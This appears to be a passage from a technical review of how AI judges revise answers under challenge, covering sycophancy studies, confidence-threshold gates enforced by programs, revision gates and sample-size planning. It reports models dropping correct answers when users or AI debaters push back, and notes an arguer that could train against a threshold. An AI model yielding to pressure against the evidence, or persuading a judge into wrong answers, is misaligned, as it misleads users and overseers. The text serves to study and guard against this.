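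Even a discriminating judge can give in if the challenger keeps trying. When Guo and colleagues offered one wrong option after another, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" and stuck with it throughout on only 49% to 70% of questions. Each new suggestion is another chance for a wrong switch, so a wrong-switch rate measured on a single challenge understates the risk in a long debate.

### What a flip rate hides

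A judge that changes its answer under pressure may be giving in, or it may have checked its work and found a mistake. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) separated these cases by replaying the same conversation with and without one line of pushback from the user. The difference between the two versions is the effect of that line, excluding answers that would have changed anyway.

In some of Huang and Zhang's questions, a model had to follow two counters through many rounds of arithmetic and decide whether one of them ended above a certain number. Each question had a definite answer, and the researchers could see whether the model had redone the calculation in its reply.

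Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to pushback by recalculating. It showed numerical work in 15% of its replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% under four of the six civil forms of pushback. Of the replies that showed work under those four forms, 85% to 94% ended with the correct answer. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, the rate at which the model gave up wrong answers was 51 percentage points higher than the rate at which it gave up correct ones.

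Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, usually changed its answer under the same statement, and did so in 98% of the replies that showed no work. It also changed correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. In one example, it announced a recalculation but showed none, then gave a new wrong number.

An evidence gate is therefore more likely to help a judge that can check the answer but doesn't always do so. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could recalculate an arithmetic problem, so a challenge was useful to it even when the challenger was wrong. A judge that can't check the answer can only follow the same instruction by deciding which side sounds better.

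Asking the judge to write down its reasons before hearing the challenge can block corrections as well as wrong switches. Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an earlier answer with a full written calculation, which was either correct or contained a planted mistake. Under two kinds of pushback that only questioned the answer, the model abandoned the correct calculation in 6% and 4% of replies and fixed the faulty one in 57% and 38%. Even so, it was 29 and 41 percentage points less likely to give up a wrong answer that came with a calculation than the same answer without one. On a new set of problems, Huang and Zhang could not confirm that correct calculations likewise made the model less likely to give up right answers.

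The form of the pushback matters too. Huang and Zhang also gave ten models short moral dilemmas. The models' ranking by how often they changed their answers when a user asserted the opposite view was almost unrelated to their ranking when a user only questioned the answer. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opposing opinion than after no pushback, but only 5 points more often after a hesitant question. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. A developer who tests judges only with hesitant questions could choose GPT-5 mini as the steadier of the two, then use it to judge an AI debater that asserts the opposite answer.

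## Thresholds on recorded confidence, enforced by a program

The evidence gate that Tang and Lin put in a prompt works only if the judge applies it properly. A program can instead decide whether to change the answer. It stores the judge's first answer and confidence, sends the judge the challenge, collects the revised answer, and outputs whichever answer the rule selects. If the threshold is 80% and the judge was 90% sure at first, the program keeps the first answer, no matter how persuaded the judge is by the end.

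A program will enforce a strict threshold even when a judge might give in. But it can't assess the question itself, so the rule works only if the recorded confidence is related to which answer is right.

### Before the revision or after it

A rule that uses only the first answer can run before the judge hears any challenge. If the judge is confident enough, the program skips the challenge, so the judge doesn't have to answer again and the arguer has no chance to persuade it. The drawback of any rule based only on prior confidence is that the quality of the challenge makes no difference.

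A rule that compares both answers has to wait for the revision, so Zhang, who calls this an acceptance policy, points out that it doesn't offer the same savings. The rule has more information, but some of it comes from a judge whom the arguer has already influenced. In the air-conditioning session, requiring confidence in the new answer to be higher than the recorded confidence in the old one would have allowed the mistaken switch.

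### Choosing a confidence signal

The simplest signal is the confidence a judge states, but AI models often state nearly the same number for every answer. In Hao and colleagues' experiment with copies of GPT-4o, stated confidence averaged 99.45 for correct first answers and 97.20 for wrong ones, so any useful threshold would have to be in the last few points of the scale.

Token probability, the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer, varies more finely. But not every developer makes it available, and it can reflect how sure the model is of its wording as well as of its answer. A third option is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This works with any model but multiplies the computation needed, and a few samples give only a few possible scores.

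*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) compared confidence signals on 60 grade-school maths answers from a DeepSeek model, four of them wrong. Three repeat samples all agreed with the original answer on all but two questions, so a threshold on agreement could single out at most two answers. Token probability was different for every answer and had the highest AUROC, 0.821. But with only four errors, the 95% interval ran from 0.475 to 1.000, so token probability may have been no better than chance.

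Confidence measures aren't interchangeable once a conversation is under way. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that four common ones responded to different parts of the same user message. It also found that a measure read from the internal activity of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, followed the answer the model kept rather than whether that answer was true.

### How choosing and being challenged distort confidence

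In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated the effect on a model's confidence of seeing its own earlier answer from the effect of being told that someone disagrees. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 2,000 questions about which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They took its confidence from token probabilities, rescaled to match its accuracy as closely as possible.

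A second prompt then gave Gemma advice that the experimenters had made up but attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or had its answer masked. Half of these prompts showed Gemma its first answer and half replaced it with "xx". A language model has no memory beyond its prompt, so the replacement removed all trace of the first answer, which is impossible with a human participant.

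Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice opposed the first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Showing Gemma its own answer raised its confidence in that answer by 21 percentage points, although this added no new information. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model.

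Simple copying doesn't explain this. In another test, Gemma had to pick the even number from a pair, and the experimenters sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own correct answers only 8.8% of the time, so its answers still depended on the question.

Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' theorem allows, while supportive advice moved it by about the right amount. The table shows the confidence at which Gemma switched half the time when advice opposed its answer. The last column follows from the earlier rule that a judge should switch when the source is more likely to be right than the prior answer.

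| Stated accuracy of the opposing model | Gemma switched half the time at | Should switch below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 50% |
| 60% | 92% | 60% |
| 70% | 96% | 70% |

Advice from a source with 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss on a two-choice question, was usually enough to make Gemma drop an answer it was 70% sure of. Some of these changes were ordinary variation, because Gemma also changed some hidden answers when it received no advice.

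The two biases can cancel out. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its first answer and a source with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' theorem, the model's confidence in that answer should fall to 63%. With the answer hidden, the average overweighting would lower it to about 37%. With the answer visible, the overweighting was about 2.0, and adding the 21-point boost gives about 67%, which is close to the correct figure.

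A threshold on confidence measured after the challenge therefore depends on whether the prompt shows the judge its first answer, and a threshold fitted with that answer visible may be badly wrong when it is hidden. Recording confidence before the challenge avoids both problems. Kumaran and colleagues found the same attachment to visible answers in GPT-4o and o1-preview, but all these models are now old. The advice also came without arguments, and whether it agreed with the model's first answer didn't depend on which answer was correct, so the experiment can't show how many of the changes were corrections.

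In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026), an AI agent records its main claims, the checks behind them and its confidence in each before it reads a user's complaint. After reading the complaint, it keeps any claim it gave at least 50% confidence unless a new check reveals an error. When reviewing software patches, five Gemini models gave up correct work in 8.9% to 28.4% of cases without the record and in at most 0.2% with it. Writing the same record after reading the complaint produced very little of this improvement.

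The record may still block corrections. On difficult exam questions, it cut the rate at which Gemini 3.8 Flash abandoned correct answers from 20.0% to 6.2%, but final accuracy stayed at 58.8%. If both figures cover the same questions, the model must also have made fewer corrections, by about the same number. Accuracy rose by 4 to 17 points for three other models. In Bui's method, the agent consults its own record, so a program that enforced the threshold might give different results.

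### Fitting a threshold and freezing it

To fit a threshold, we need cases with known correct answers, and the program must have stored the judge's first answer, confidence and revised answer for each. We can then work out what each candidate threshold would have done, without running the judge again. We risk choosing a threshold that did well on those cases by luck.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured this danger for a pair of AI judges choosing the better of two responses. JEV is a cheap service that returns a probability for each option and no text. If its confidence reaches the threshold, its verdict stands. Otherwise, it is replaced by the verdict of GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive model. The rule switches verdicts based on prior confidence, but GPT-6 judges independently and doesn't try to persuade anyone. On 350 difficult pairs, always taking GPT-6's verdict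 would have corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors and changed 9 of its correct verdicts to wrong ones.

To save money, they wanted the lowest threshold that lost no more than two points of accuracy compared with always using GPT-6. One way to choose it is to take the lowest threshold that meets this limit on the labelled cases. A more cautious way also allows for chance:

average difference − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02

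The difference for each case is +1 if the rule is right and GPT-6 is wrong, −1 if the rule is wrong and GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. Here s is the standard deviation of these differences and n is the number of cases. On one set of 100 pairs, a threshold of 0.90 lost exactly two points, which met the simple limit. But the lower bound for that threshold was a loss of 4.3 points, so the cautious method chose 0.95, which lost nothing on those pairs.

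In 40% to 50% of simulations, the simple method chose a threshold that lost more than two points on the remaining cases, however many labelled cases it used. The cautious method did so in about 5% of simulations with 96 cases, and in 0.6% with a separate threshold for each kind of question.

Li and colleagues fixed a threshold for each of two new question sets, then ran the system on 570 new pairs. It matched GPT-6's accuracy on both sets (88.2% and 94.7%), but it had to send 74% of the pairs to GPT-6. JEV alone was right on 76.1% of the pairs.

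For a judge with 90% prior accuracy, 100 labelled cases would include only about 10 errors. A threshold fitted on those cases would depend mostly on how well it prevents wrong switches, because there would be few corrections for it to block.

The labelled cases also need to resemble the cases the rule will be applied to. One threshold, fitted on 96 pairs, only 32 of them difficult, lost 4.8 points on new difficult pairs. Small changes to a threshold can matter too. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, raising the threshold for holding a debate from 0.70 to 0.75 increased the share of cases debated from 14% to 48% and removed more than half of the improvement in the classification score. About a third of the model's confidence scores must have fallen between those two values.

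Freezing the threshold also requires freezing the model version, the prompt and the form of the question. JEV's probabilities differed by 5.5 points on average depending on whether it was asked to choose between two labels or to say whether one of them was correct.

A frozen threshold can still fail when a wrong answer is well presented. Among verdicts that JEV gave with at least 90% confidence, 1.5% were wrong when the better response was more elaborate, and 7.9% were wrong when the worse response was more elaborate. When JEV assessed free-form responses without reference material, its confidence averaged 91% but separated correct from incorrect verdicts no better than chance (AUROC 0.498), so no threshold would have helped.

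### Gates on a model's own revisions

Zhang's study tested 29 open models on three tasks: BoolQ (reading questions), GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and Corr2Cause (judging whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Each model answered and then reconsidered its answer. A separate program, trained on cases with known answers, predicted whether revising would help. It used only information from the first answer, such as token probabilities, the margin between options, and whether the answer was in the expected format.

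| Task and model | Keep first answer | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Corr2Cause, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, the gate let through 276 corrections and 106 wrong switches, a net gain of 170 correct answers, while revising everything would have lost 278. For Llama-3.1-8B, it blocked 20 wrong switches but also 12 corrections, so it produced only 8 more correct answers than free revision.

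On Corr2Cause, the gate for the DeepSeek model seems to have blocked a larger share of corrections than of wrong switches. It let through 138 of 301 corrections (46%) and 33 of 50 wrong switches (66%). Blocking the same number of changes at random would have worked better. Zhang hasn't confirmed that the two sets of counts cover the same cases, though they reproduce the accuracies in the table.

The gate kept Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy exactly at its initial level, preventing a net gain of about 621 correct answers. It may have blocked every revision or let through equal numbers of corrections and wrong switches, but we can't tell which from the accuracies alone.

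Gates beat both keeping the original answer and revising it in 19 of 25 cases on BoolQ, 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Revision also did the most harm on BoolQ, lowering accuracy for 20 of 28 models, so a gate had more wrong switches to prevent. Simple thresholds on confidence or token probability, without the trained program, beat both alternatives in 10 of 17 cases on BoolQ but only 1 of 15 on Corr2Cause.

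These results are exploratory. Some earlier versions of the training program set thresholds on the same data they used for evaluation, and Zhang couldn't trace every result to a frozen threshold and a separate test set. The 86.0% may therefore be too high. The models also reconsidered their answers with no new evidence and nobody arguing for the other side, so a gate that works here might not work against a persuasive opponent.

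### Perfect ranking, no corrections

A signal can identify wrong answers almost perfectly without leading to any corrections. Sethi had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, carry out 30 household tasks in a text-based game. At each step, a program reworded the prompt three times and checked whether the model proposed the same action. If fewer than half of the proposed actions matched, the program replaced the action with a newly sampled one.

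Average agreement predicted task success with an AUROC of 0.990. But the model completed the same 11 tasks with and without the program, and using the program took more than four times as many model calls. A threshold can identify answers that are probably wrong, but changing them improves accuracy only if the new answers are right.

In a second experiment, on the 60 maths problems, Sethi's three checking programs never replaced an answer, so we can't tell from their results whether replacing answers would have helped. Anyone testing a switching rule should report how often the rule allowed a change and how often it blocked one, along with final accuracy.

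Even a perfect rule couldn't have shown a significant benefit over never switching on those problems. The model got 56 of the 60 right at first, so there were at most four corrections to make. Four corrections with no losses give p = 0.125 in the usual paired test, and it takes six to reach p < 0.05.

This limit matters more as models improve, because a better model makes fewer errors on the same test. Sethi estimates that the experiment would have needed 157 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point improvement.

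### Replacing a threshold with named conditions

In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) tried a confidence threshold in a working system and replaced it. AskALCF answers questions from users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory and works out why some answers fail. A fixed list of 28 rules first assigns a cause, such as missing documentation or a failed search. An AI judge then looks for further evidence and may challenge this prior answer by proposing a different cause.

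The table shows how often each policy agreed with human experts on 99 cases used to develop the system and 45 separate ones.

| When the judge may overrule the list | Development cases | Separate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73% | 64% |
| Always | 80% | 71% |
| If its confidence is at least 0.8 | 77% | 67% |
| If the list used one of seven weak rules | 81% | 71% |

Switching only above the confidence threshold did better than never switching but worse than always switching, so the threshold blocked more corrections than wrong switches. Jiang and colleagues explain that the judge's confidence reflected the type and amount of evidence it had found rather than the chance that its proposal was right. Confidence was often highest when the judge and the list already agreed and there was nothing to change.

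They changed to conditions based on the evidence behind the list's answer. The judge was most useful when that evidence was missing or weak, because the judge could search for more. It was less reliable when the answer was based on positive evidence that the judge couldn't improve on. On all 150 expert-labelled cases, this rule produced nine corrections and no wrong switches.

The named conditions haven't been shown to be more accurate than always accepting the judge's proposal. On the separate cases, the two policies tied, and the confidence threshold was only about two cases behind. Jiang and colleagues chose the conditions mainly because people can inspect them and because they limit the damage if the judge gets worse.

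### A test plan for lost corrections

Suppose a judge has 90% prior accuracy, and we want to know how often a frozen threshold blocks a correction. Because the program acts on stored answers, one set of runs is enough:

1. Record the judge's first answer and confidence on new questions with known answers.
2. Present the challenge on every question, including those where the rule would normally skip it, and record the revised answer and confidence.
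3. Apply the frozen threshold to the records and count the corrections and wrong switches that it blocks and allows.
4. Compare the result with never switching and with switching freely.
5. Repeat some of the runs with nothing changed, to see how much the answers vary by themselves.

The last step guards against mistaking noise for an effect. In AskALCF, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning altered 9 of 171 results in one run and 11 in another. The only maths answer that improved under Sethi's programs also varied when the model received the same prompt again.

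For a 95% margin of error of 10 percentage points, the number of initially wrong cases needed is:

n = 1.96² × p(1−p) / 0.10²

Here p is the share of wrong first answers on which the rule blocks a correction. We don't know p in advance, so we use 0.5, which gives the largest n, 97 wrong first answers. If 90% of first answers are right, getting 97 wrong ones takes about 970 questions on average, or about 1,140 to be 95% sure.

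Estimating the share of *corrections* that the rule blocks takes more questions, because only errors the judge would otherwise fix count towards the 97.

| What we want to estimate within 10 points | Wrong first answers needed | Questions at 80% prior accuracy | At 90% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost corrections as a share of wrong first answers | 97 | 485 | 970 | 1,940 |
| Share of corrections blocked, if the judge fixes half its errors | 194 | 970 | 1,940 | 3,880 |
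| Share of corrections blocked, if the judge fixes a fifth | 485 | 2,425 | 4,850 | 9,700 |

Tang and Lin's gate trials had 21 to 33 wrong answers per model, so the margin of error for the first of these measures could be as large as 17 to 21 percentage points.

Suppose the judge's first answer is correct on 873 of the 970 questions and wrong on the other 97. Without the threshold, the judge makes 87 wrong switches and 58 corrections. The threshold blocks 60 of the wrong switches and 24 of the corrections.

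| Policy | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never switch | 873 | 90.0% |
| Switch freely | 844 | 87.0% |
| Use the threshold | 880 | 90.7% |

The rule blocks 24 of the 58 corrections, or 41%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Those 24 are 25% of the 97 wrong first answers, with a margin of about 9 points. The rule gets 36 more answers right than switching freely, and that gain is very unlikely to be chance. It gets 7 more right than never switching, but that gain could easily be chance, since it is the difference between 34 accepted corrections and 27 accepted wrong switches.

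Correct first answers make up 90% of this judge's cases, so a small error in the measured wrong-switch rate has a large effect on the estimate of overall accuracy. Testing equal numbers of right and wrong first answers would save money, but it would include only 97 correct ones. If the true wrong-switch rate under the rule is about 5%, that sample would leave a margin of error of about 4 points in overall accuracy from that rate alone. Testing all 873 correct answers reduces the margin to about 1.3 points.

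These counts apply only to the arguer that produced the challenges. If the arguer will know about the threshold or train against it, the test needs another 97 cases in which the judge's initial answer is wrong, with new challenges from an arguer that has had time to adapt.
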